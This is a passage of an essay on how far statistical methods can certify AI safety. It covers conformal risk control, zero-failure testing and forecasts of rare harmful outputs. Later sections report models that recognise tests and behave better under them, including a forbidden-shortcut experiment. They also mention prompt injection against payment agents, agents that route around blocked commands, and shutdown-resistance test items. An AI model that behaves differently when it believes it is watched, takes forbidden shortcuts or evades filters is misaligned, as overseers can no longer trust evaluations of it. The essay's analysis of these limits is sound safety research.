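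The critical coupling depends on the whole network, so inspecting a single agent cannot reveal it. It can also fall when the group grows. Neighbours can all deviate in opposite directions in a ring of six, but not in a ring of five, because five is odd. Going from five agents to six therefore lowers $\lambda_{\min}(A)$ to −1 and the critical coupling from 0.124 to 0.10. With a coupling of 0.11, five agents would be stable, but adding an identical sixth would make the group unstable.

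Separate certificates can still combine if each one allows for the worst that the other agents might do. In Nagaraj's model, any network is stable if the coupling $\gamma$ is below $\alpha$, whatever the network's size. The agent with the largest deviation is pulled back at $\alpha$ times that deviation. The other agents push it outwards at no more than $\gamma$ times the same amount, because their own deviations are no larger, so the largest deviation shrinks. Each agent's owner could check this condition alone, but it can be stricter than necessary. It would limit a complete network of five agents to a coupling of 0.10, although that network is stable up to 0.40.

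All these thresholds depend on strong simplifications. The equations are linear, every agent has the same $\alpha$, and $\Phi$ and the noise level never change. Nagaraj treats $W_k$ as a summary of an agent's state because the assumptions would be indefensible for the billions of raw parameters in a language model. Simulations gave critical couplings of 0.404, 0.120 and 0.100 for the three networks, close to the predictions. But the simulations used the same equations, so they test the algebra rather than real AI systems. Stability in this model means only that agents stay near their validated states, so a stable system is no safer than those states were.

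Another of Nagaraj's simulations is less convincing as evidence that separate checks fail. Ten uncoupled agents all receive the same small hidden push. No agent exceeds its individual limit, but the group exceeds its joint limit. However, the individual limit is twice the normal level, while the joint limit is only 1.5 times normal. Under an individual limit of 1.5 times normal, nine of the ten agents would have failed. A joint measure does have an advantage here, because random variations partly cancel in a sum over many agents, which makes a small shared push easier to detect.

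### A check that a diverging system passes

A regulator who wanted continuing assurance might ask a company to prove every day that its systems' Lyapunov function $V$ is expected to fall fast enough. The natural requirement is

$$\text{expected rate of change of } V < -aV + b,$$

with $a$ and $b$ fixed in advance. Nagaraj proves that this check is empty. If the company has declared a coupling that the certificate accepts, the inequality holds for every possible state of the agents, so confirming it for today's state adds no information.

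Worse, the check gets easier to pass as the agents move further from normal. Suppose a single agent's declared model predicts that $V$ changes at a rate of $-0.2V + 0.005$, and the rule requires a rate below $-0.15V + 0.006$. At the normal level, $V = 0.025$, the agent passes by about 0.002. If the declared model is wrong and $V$ has risen to 1,000, the same calculation predicts a rapid fall, and the agent passes by 50. Despite this result, Nagaraj's paper later recommends submitting such a proof every day.

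Stability in the model depends on whether $\gamma$ is below its limit, and a company needs to prove that only once for each configuration. Nagaraj designs a cryptographic proof that would let the company do so without revealing the matrix $A$. The proof would show that the declared numbers meet the condition, but someone would still have to check that they describe the real systems. For daily monitoring, Nagaraj suggests checking whether $V$ stays within the range the model predicts, a check the agent at 1,000 would fail immediately.

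## What does a calibrated confidence threshold guarantee?

Nobody has the equations needed to build a Lyapunov or barrier function for a deployed language model, but many models can attach a confidence score to each answer. A company can let the system act only when that score passes a threshold, and have it abstain or ask a person otherwise. Statisticians can limit how often such a system goes wrong without knowing how it works, provided they have labelled examples and assume that the next case resembles them.

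A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A calibrated system can still do a lot of harm. If the coding agent reports 90% confidence that each change it makes is harmless, and one change in ten is harmful, it is calibrated but makes 100 harmful changes in every 1,000. A threshold would not help, because every change has the same score and the company would have to approve all of them or none.

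### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit $\alpha$, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, use it to decide when a helpful model may act alone and when a more cautious model or a human should choose. For the coding agent, the method would work like this:

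1. The company collects $n$ past changes, and experts label each one harmful or harmless.
2. It defines a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, between 0 and some maximum $B$, for each change $i$ and each threshold $\lambda$. Here the loss is 1 if the change is harmful and its confidence is high enough for it to go live without human review. Otherwise the loss is 0, so $B = 1$. A stricter threshold must never increase the loss.
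3. For each threshold, the company adds up the $n$ losses, adds $B$, and divides by $n+1$.
4. It adopts the least strict threshold at which this corrected average is at most $\alpha$:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \leq \alpha\right\}.$$

The extra $B$ assumes the worst possible outcome for the next, unseen change. With 999 labelled changes and a limit of 1%, the company can lower the threshold until nine of the harmful changes would have gone live, since $(9+1)/1000$ is 1%. The theorem is that $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \leq \alpha$, which here means the chance that the next change is harmful and goes live unreviewed is at most 1%.

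The proof assumes that the $n$ labelled cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, but tasks that gradually get harder are not, because the hardest task is more likely to come last.

The proof compares the company's threshold $\hat\lambda$ with the threshold $\lambda^*$ that someone could choose if they also knew the new case's loss. This is the least strict threshold at which the plain average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. The company assumed the worst about the new case, so $\hat\lambda$ is at least as strict as $\lambda^*$. Stricter thresholds never increase the loss, so the new case's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no greater than at $\lambda^*$. Because the cases are exchangeable and $\lambda^*$ does not depend on their order, the new case is equally likely to be any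 of the $n+1$. Its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is therefore the average of all their losses, which is at most $\alpha$, and its expected loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no greater.

A poor confidence score makes the system less useful but does not break the guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule that aims to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%, with 95% confidence. Under this rule, the small model Qwen3-4B could answer 85% of multiple-choice science questions when the score was based on the probability of the chosen option, but only 5% when the score came from a separate classifier that predicted correctness poorly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) points out that a system can even satisfy such a certificate by blocking everything.

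Poor labels can weaken the guarantee more. If the experts miss one in five harmful changes, regardless of score, the true rate can be as high as 1.25% under a certified limit of 1%.

### An average over cases

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expected loss in the theorem is an average over both the calibration examples and the new case. A company draws only one set of calibration examples, and that set may produce a threshold that is too lax. If the coding agent's scores have no ties and its unfiltered harm rate is well above 1%, the true rate of unreviewed harm exceeds 1% for about 46% of the sets of 999 changes the company might draw, and exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of them. Stricter versions of the method, including the one Salem and colleagues used, replace the average with an upper confidence limit, so that only a small share of calibration sets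 should produce a threshold that is too lax.

The guarantee doesn't hold for each subgroup either. If a group makes up a share $p$ of all cases, an overall limit of $\alpha$ permits a harm rate of up to $\alpha/p$ within the group, because all the harm could fall there. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this for agents that send emails or make payments. An attacker can hide text in a web page or an email that makes the agent pay the wrong account. The agent's commands consist of fields, such as the recipient and the message, and a detector scores how much untrusted text seems to have influenced each field.

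Fields that set the target of an action made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall violation limit of 1% could permit violations in about 8% of target fields. On one benchmark, a threshold with an overall limit of 10% kept the total violation rate to 2.9% but let through every target field that an attacker had changed. Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field, which is the right remedy when the dangerous type is known and common enough to calibrate a threshold for it.

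The choice of cases in the average also matters. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) limits wrong answers to 6.5% of mathematics problems. On the harder of its two test sets, Qwen3-8B submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems, within the limit. But it submitted answers to only about 22% of them, so about a quarter of the answers a user would have seen were wrong.

### A million labelled cases

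The correction also puts a floor under the risk that the method can certify. Even if none of the $n$ calibration examples produces a loss, the corrected average is still $B/(n+1)$. With losses of up to 1, no limit below $1/(n+1)$ can pass:

| Limit on risk | Labelled cases needed, with no losses among them |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

Labeling the cases in the last row would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work at ten minutes a label. A claim with 95% confidence requires about three times as many cases, as in ordinary testing that finds no failures.

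Rahman and colleagues ran into this floor with a much looser limit of 1%. Fields containing login credentials were so rare that each calibration set had at most 22 of them. The average floor ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% across models, so no model could meet the limit. Pooling credentials with the other high-risk fields lowered the floor to below 0.5%, but the resulting certificate covers the pool as a whole, not credentials alone. The most dangerous actions are often rare, and when they are, nobody has enough data to set separate thresholds for them.

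### A published guarantee that fails

Users usually care about the error rate among the questions a system answers, which is harder to certify than the error rate over all questions. Lowering the threshold can raise this rate by admitting a wrong answer or reduce it by admitting a right one. The loss therefore no longer moves in one direction as the threshold falls, and the step in the proof that compares $\hat\lambda$ with $\lambda^*$ fails. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, showed that the risk can exceed its limit by an arbitrary amount in this case.

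*LEC* (2025) nevertheless proposed a rule for limiting the error rate among accepted answers. For a target of 20%, a threshold qualifies if the calibration examples above it include at least five correct answers, plus four more for every wrong one. The rule picks the least strict threshold that qualifies. The paper presented this as a guarantee under exchangeability and reported error rates below the target in its experiments.

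Wang, first author on *LEC*, later refuted the guarantee with Ye and other colleagues in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026). They constructed a population in which a model is always right on its most confident 10% of questions, always wrong on the next 10%, right on the next 40% and wrong on the rest. They applied the published rule to 25 independent calibration examples from this population, with a target error rate of 20%. An exact calculation over every possible combination of examples gives a true error rate of 20.80% among accepted answers.

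The excess is small, but it occurs even without distribution shift, mislabelling or attempts to game the score. The rule searches many thresholds and keeps the least strict one that looks acceptable, so it tends to pick thresholds where the calibration examples happened to contain too few errors. On three question-answering benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that the rule's measured error rate exceeded its target in 21 of 60 configurations. The excess stood out from the variation between random splits of the data in only four of these.

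*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the proof but makes the choice of threshold more cautious. Under the *LEC* rule, no threshold could pass, because correct answers would no longer count in a threshold's favour. Wang and colleagues instead certify a strict threshold on separate data and allow only a limited search beyond it. With this method, Qwen2.5-32B could answer 78% of one set of common-sense questions, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B could answer only 0.4% of a set of trivia questions.

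### How far risk can rise under shift

If the new cases come from a different distribution, exchangeability fails, but the damage has a limit. Let $P$ be the old distribution of cases, each with its correct label, and $Q$ the new one. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

For a fixed threshold and losses between 0 and 1, the change in expected loss is

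$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \mathbb{E}_P[L] = \sum_x \bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr)L(x) \leq \sum_{x:\,Q(x) > P(x)} \bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The risk can rise only through cases that have become more common. These add at most their total extra probability, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, which happens if the loss is 1 on all of them, so the new risk is at most $\alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. If 5% of the coding agent's tasks are now of a kind that never occurred before and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.05 and the limit rises from 1% to 6%.

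Rahman and colleagues note that this bound is useful only when someone knows the distance or can bound it tightly. This is very hard for text. Two large samples of requests to a language model will have almost no requests in common, even if they come from the same distribution, so comparing how often each request occurs would suggest a distance near 1. A program that tries to tell old cases from new ones can establish a minimum distance. If it is right 70% of the time on an equal mix, the distance is at least 0.4. But the certificate needs a maximum, and a program's failure to tell the cases apart doesn't establish one, since a better program might succeed. The right answers can also change while the requests stay the same, as when a software update makes a once harmless command dangerous. Detecting such a change requires new labels.

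For very small risks, the distance would have to be even smaller. If a system's certified risk is one in a million, a distance of one in 100,000 raises the bound elevenfold. An evaluator would need about 100,000 new cases to expect one example of such a change.

### Thresholds under shift

A small change in how people use a system can push errors above the limit a threshold was set to enforce. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on science questions to keep errors among answered questions to at most 10%, and the measured rate was 7.3%. They then changed only the prompt template. Errors rose to 7.8% with a formal, academic wording and to 20.3% with a template that asked the model to reason step by step. A new threshold, set on examples with the reasoning template, brought the rate down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

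A change in the mix of questions also caused violations. Salem and colleagues calibrated the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix that was half hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% in their ordinary tests. Its average error rate was 9.9%, so many of these violations must have been slight. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty eliminated the violations for two of the three models.

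Rahman and colleagues created a growing shift by adding noise to their detector in nine stages, and set a limit of 2% on violations in high-risk fields. With a fixed threshold modelled on an earlier defence, the violation rate rose from 1.7% to 5.7%. With a fixed threshold for each type of field, it passed 2% only at a total variation distance of about 0.41. The bound at that distance allows a rate of up to 43%, so it can greatly overestimate the violations that a particular shift causes. Recalibrating the thresholds as the noise grew kept the rate between 0.1% and 0.5%. In a separate test with eight other changes of model or attack, the fixed thresholds for each type of field kept violations within the limit in all eight cases. This is good evidence of robustness to those changes, though Rahman and colleagues rightly do not call it a certificate.

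Another approach is to keep testing the threshold while the system is in use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents an *anytime-valid* method, whose guarantee is meant to hold at every moment, not only at the end of a planned test. The method works like a series of bets against the claim that a threshold is unsafe. For a target error rate of 20%, one possible bet starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 for each correct answer the threshold would release and by 0.6 for each wrong one. If the true error rate is 20%, the stake does not grow on average, because $0.8 \times 1.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1$. The chance that it ever reaches 150 is then at most 1 in 150. A stake of 150 is therefore strong evidence that the error rate is below 20%, and 53 correct answers in a row would be enough to reach it.

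Khosravi and Huo compared ten methods in sixteen settings with ten runs each, using medical and mathematics questions. In thirteen of the settings they arranged the questions so that the difficulty changed along the way. A run failed if the error rate among released answers rose above the target after an initial period. The table gives the results for five of the methods:

| Method | Settings with a failed run | Settings with no answers at all | Failed runs out of 160 |
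|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid betting | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Fixed threshold chosen by statistical tests | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Conformal method adjusted for shift | 12 | 0 | 99 |
| Answering everything | 16 | 0 | 160 |

Conformal risk control failed in all ten runs in two of the mathematics settings, and in one of them its error rate reached 14.6% against a target of 5%. The anytime-valid method never failed, but it gave no answers in nine settings, contrary to the paper's claim that this never happens. Most of those refusals were probably justified. The method found no acceptable threshold for the medical questions at targets of 5% and 10%, even in the paper's main tests, where the questions came in random order.

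The method has two more serious limitations. Success on easy questions is no evidence about harder ones that come later, so the theorem also needs a limit on how fast the error rate can drift. The method also needs a reliable automatic check of all answers during deployment, including those the system withholds. If such a check were available before release, the operator could just withhold every answer that failed it. The method is therefore most useful where the check's results arrive later, or where checking every answer costs too much. Khosravi and Huo have a version that checks only a random share of answers, but checking a fifth of them makes certification take about five times as long.

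### Recalibration

Defenders of conformal methods can reply that shift is a reason to recalibrate rather than abandon the method. The theory supports them, since a threshold set on fresh labelled examples from the new distribution restores the full guarantee without retraining. When the limit is generous, recalibrating can take only a few hundred labelled examples, according to both Salem and colleagues and Chen and Li.

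With too few labels for calibration, a system can answer few questions or none. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from one set of questions to another, 25 new labels were too few to certify any threshold at a 10% limit, so the model could answer nothing. With 50 labels it could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%. For a limit of one in a million, every recalibration would need another million labels. A company that changes its prompts or updates its model every month could not collect them fast enough.

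Recalibration can also show that a score is of little use under new conditions. Rahman and colleagues tested a detector that relied on attacks copying the attacker's text word for word, using attacks that no longer did so. With the old threshold, attackers changed an average of 4.8% of all target fields without being blocked, and 60% in the worst case. The limit was 2%. Recalibration brought the average down to 0.04%, but only by blocking or altering 84% of the harmless fields.

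Someone also has to notice the shift before it does much damage. Suppose the coding agent makes 1,000 changes a day, experts label ten of them at random, and the rate of unreviewed harm doubles from 1% to 2%. A standard test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs roughly 800 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Collecting them takes 80 days, during which the agent makes about 1,600 harmful changes instead of 800. A faster check would need more labels per day, and even one catastrophic change could be unacceptable. An attacker who looks for inputs where the score is wrong, or a developer who trains the system against the score, can cause a much more abrupt shift.

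The threshold can itself cause a shift. Ray shows that once a filter's decisions affect what an agent does next, records of the agent running without the filter may not be enough to predict how the two will behave together. A coding agent whose command is blocked may try to get the same result another way, and the old calibration examples would not include such attempts. The company would have to collect its labels with the filter on, and each new threshold could change the agent's behaviour again.

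## How much can a measured failure rate prove?

A company can also run its system on many tasks and count the failures, without using confidence scores. The coding agent's original test worked this way, allowing at most one harmful task in 1,000. Like a conformal guarantee, the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to cases from the same population as the tests. Within that population, the strength of the bound depends mainly on the number of tests.

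### The rule of three

Suppose the agent does harm in a fraction $p$ of tasks, and the company runs $n$ independent tests. Each test is clean with probability $1-p$, so they are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

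The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ tests without a failure, the bound is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

The 95% confidence level means that a system whose failure rate is above the bound has less than a 5% chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean that 95% of the systems with clean records are within the bound. If a company only ever builds agents with a failure rate of 0.2%, about one in 400 of them will get through 3,000 tests without a failure, and every one that does will exceed the bound of 0.1%.

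The coding agent's original test supports less than the company wanted to claim. A perfect record on 1,000 tasks gives a bound of 0.3%, and one harmful task raises it to about 0.47%, nearly five times the intended limit of 0.1%. An agent that does harm in three tasks per thousand would pass that test about 20% of the time. To support the limit of 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean tests, and even that permits a great deal of harm if people use the agent a billion times a day:

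| Clean tests | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound permits |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These bounds assume that the tests are independent and that reviewers notice every failure. If the 3,000 tests are really 30 tasks with 100 trivial variations each, and the agent handles all variations of a task alike, the company has only 30 independent results and a bound of about 10%.

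The mix of tests matters too. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. One of its simulated tests has 600 minors, 100 for each year of age from 12 to 17. If the software catches all of them, the bound on its average miss rate is 0.5%. For 17-year-olds alone the bound is 3%, which is the relevant figure for a shop where nearly every minor who tries to buy alcohol is 17.

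A system's *operational profile* describes how people will use it. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) build this profile explicitly into their reliability estimates. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can know the profile perfectly for a system as complex as a self-driving car. He therefore treats a measured failure rate as a proxy for the real one, and asks for further evidence about the model's weaknesses and the safeguards that catch its errors.

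### One failure in a billion hours

Safety engineers faced the limits of testing long before language models existed. To show with 95% confidence that a flight computer meets aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, they would have to run it for about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years.

Two papers from 1993 explain why more sophisticated statistics do not close the gap. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. A single computer that just met this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Their argument allows that testing could be practical for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and a tester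 can check each input in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing.

Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from the bugs they fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that still failed about once in 1,300 inputs after six bugs had been removed. The trend suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs appear early, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The paper adds that a fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures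 to trust it.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

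Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their model of such ignorance, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. Anyone much more confident than this needs reasons beyond the test.

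### Standards, backups and track records

Regulators do rely on other reasons. The guidelines for aircraft software specify good practice in design, checking and documentation, but no numerical failure rate for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation regulators thus demand extreme reliability but accept evidence that cannot establish it. An avionics standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* still gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods were not trustworthy enough. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, does recommend statistical testing, but with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

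British nuclear guidelines took a more convincing approach by not letting anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure can support a claim of this size. An AI company could similarly limit the damage an agent can do when it fails, so that the agent itself need not be extraordinarily reliable.

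A good track record adds only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all of $n$ earlier projects, and there is no other evidence about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next project misses its target. The estimate also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for an AI model promoted for its new capabilities.

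Cheap computing has since weakened part of the 1993 argument. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the results are judged accurately. Both doubts apply to AI companies, which could more easily run 3 billion tests of a coding agent than check 3 billion sets of code changes for subtle flaws.

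Some engineers conclude that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that a calculation showing little reason for confidence is useful to the public. This seems right, provided that regulators don't take the calculation on trust. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

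### Forecasting failures from clean tests

A test with no failures can reveal more if the tester also measures how close the model came to failing. A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two models can both answer 900 queries safely even though one was far more likely to give a harmful answer.

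Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse queries than the test did. Jones and colleagues estimate how much worse in three steps:

1. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line, $\psi = c + d \ln n$, where $\psi$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches.
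3. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight at high scores.

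Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it is multiplied by the same two thirds for every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then elicit the behavior about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

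In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They computed how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer, then used small samples of queries to forecast the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

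The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 by a factor of 100.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
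| Chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts across all sample sizes were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. These figures make it useful as a warning system, but it can't certify a system safe, because it underestimates the risk too often and gives no limit on the size of the error.

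Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure, sampling up to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking each for a key piece of dangerous information. In some cases, a query in the larger set had an elicitation probability above one half even though no test query did, and the method predicted this 75% of the time. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, along with multiple-choice questions such as whether to resist being shut down. The forecast for the worst instructions was off by only 0.05 on average, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

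All of these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their largest deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests. Forecasting from 90,000 queries to a billion would span about four orders of magnitude, which they think is feasible but have not tried.

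### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that perfectly copies users' requests may still give the wrong failure rate if something else in it reveals that it is a test. A model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested, may behave better in the test than in real use. It may also behave worse, because it recognises that a simulated action has no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the broadest measurement of how well models recognize tests, gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families,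 the newest model scored highest. But the models were reading finished records in answer to a direct question, so the scores do not establish how often a model notices a test while working on it.

Reading a model's output is not enough to tell whether it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, notes on Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a search of the model's internal activity that found signs of this awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In about 86% of the turns with clear signs, the model's output did not mention a test. Anthropic later described the rates of awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and said that this model, too, did not always put its awareness into words.

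The latest figures suggest that awareness of being tested also affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge concluded from internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. The 29% figure for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure. But cheema objects that the report hardly estimates whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

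One such estimate comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

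Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This was reasonable, because the evaluator could not tell how much the recognition had changed the results.

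### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

Running more tests reduces the error due to chance, but not the error that arises when a system behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose the coding agent does harm in 1% of real tasks but recognises every test and does no harm there. After it passes 3,000 tests, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. After 3 billion, the bound falls to one in a billion, but the agent still does harm in 1% of real tasks.

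Fable 5.2's results show the same problem when the measured rate is not zero. If a company ran 300 tests that were labeled as tests and found shortcuts in 7%, the usual 95% range would be about 4% to 10%. With 30,000 tests, it would narrow to between 6.7% and 7.3%. Neither range includes the 34% measured without the label. Running more labeled tests makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error the label introduces.

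Partial awareness would be manageable under one condition. Suppose the agent recognises a share $s$ of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, while the rest are typical of real tasks. Then only $(1-s)n$ of the tests carry any information, and the bound after $n$ clean tests becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-s)\,n}.$$

If $s$ is 43%, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of about 0.18% instead of 0.1%, and the company can get back to 0.1% by running 2,300 more tests. But the tests that the agent fails to recognise are probably not typical. An obvious chance to delete a customer database looks more like a test than a routine bug fix does. If the agent recognises every database test, the company learns nothing about the risk of a deleted database, however many bug fixes it checks.

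Evaluators therefore need different tests, such as suppressing a model's internal signals of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes researchers who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what difference to look for because they had trained the model to show it. For an ordinary model, an evaluator needs access to its internals and a way to know that no awareness of the test remains.

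Evaluators can also make tests more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployment, based on internal use of the company's coding agent. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Failures in real use are the most direct evidence, because no one has to assume that a test resembles real use. At a billion uses a day, it would take three days to collect the 3 billion cases needed to bound the failure rate at one in a billion. By then any harm would already have happened, and someone would still have to find it among 3 billion results.

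## Is there a safe ratio of oversight to capability?

Overseers, human or AI, have to find a few harmful results among billions. As systems do more work and become more skilled, one proposal is to increase oversight in proportion, keeping some safe ratio constant. That ratio could be the share of a system's output that reviewers examine, the overseer's skill relative to the system's, or a company's effort on safety relative to capability. Holding one of these ratios constant does not maintain the others. A company that doubles its reviewers when a system's output doubles may still leave them checking a system that has become much more skilled than they are.

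### Ten thousand changes a day

Suppose a company's coding agents make 10,000 changes a day and its reviewers can examine 500 of them. The ratio is 5%, but it gives no clue to whether the reviewers notice what is wrong. If they pick changes at random, the share of harmful changes they catch is

$$c \times d,$$

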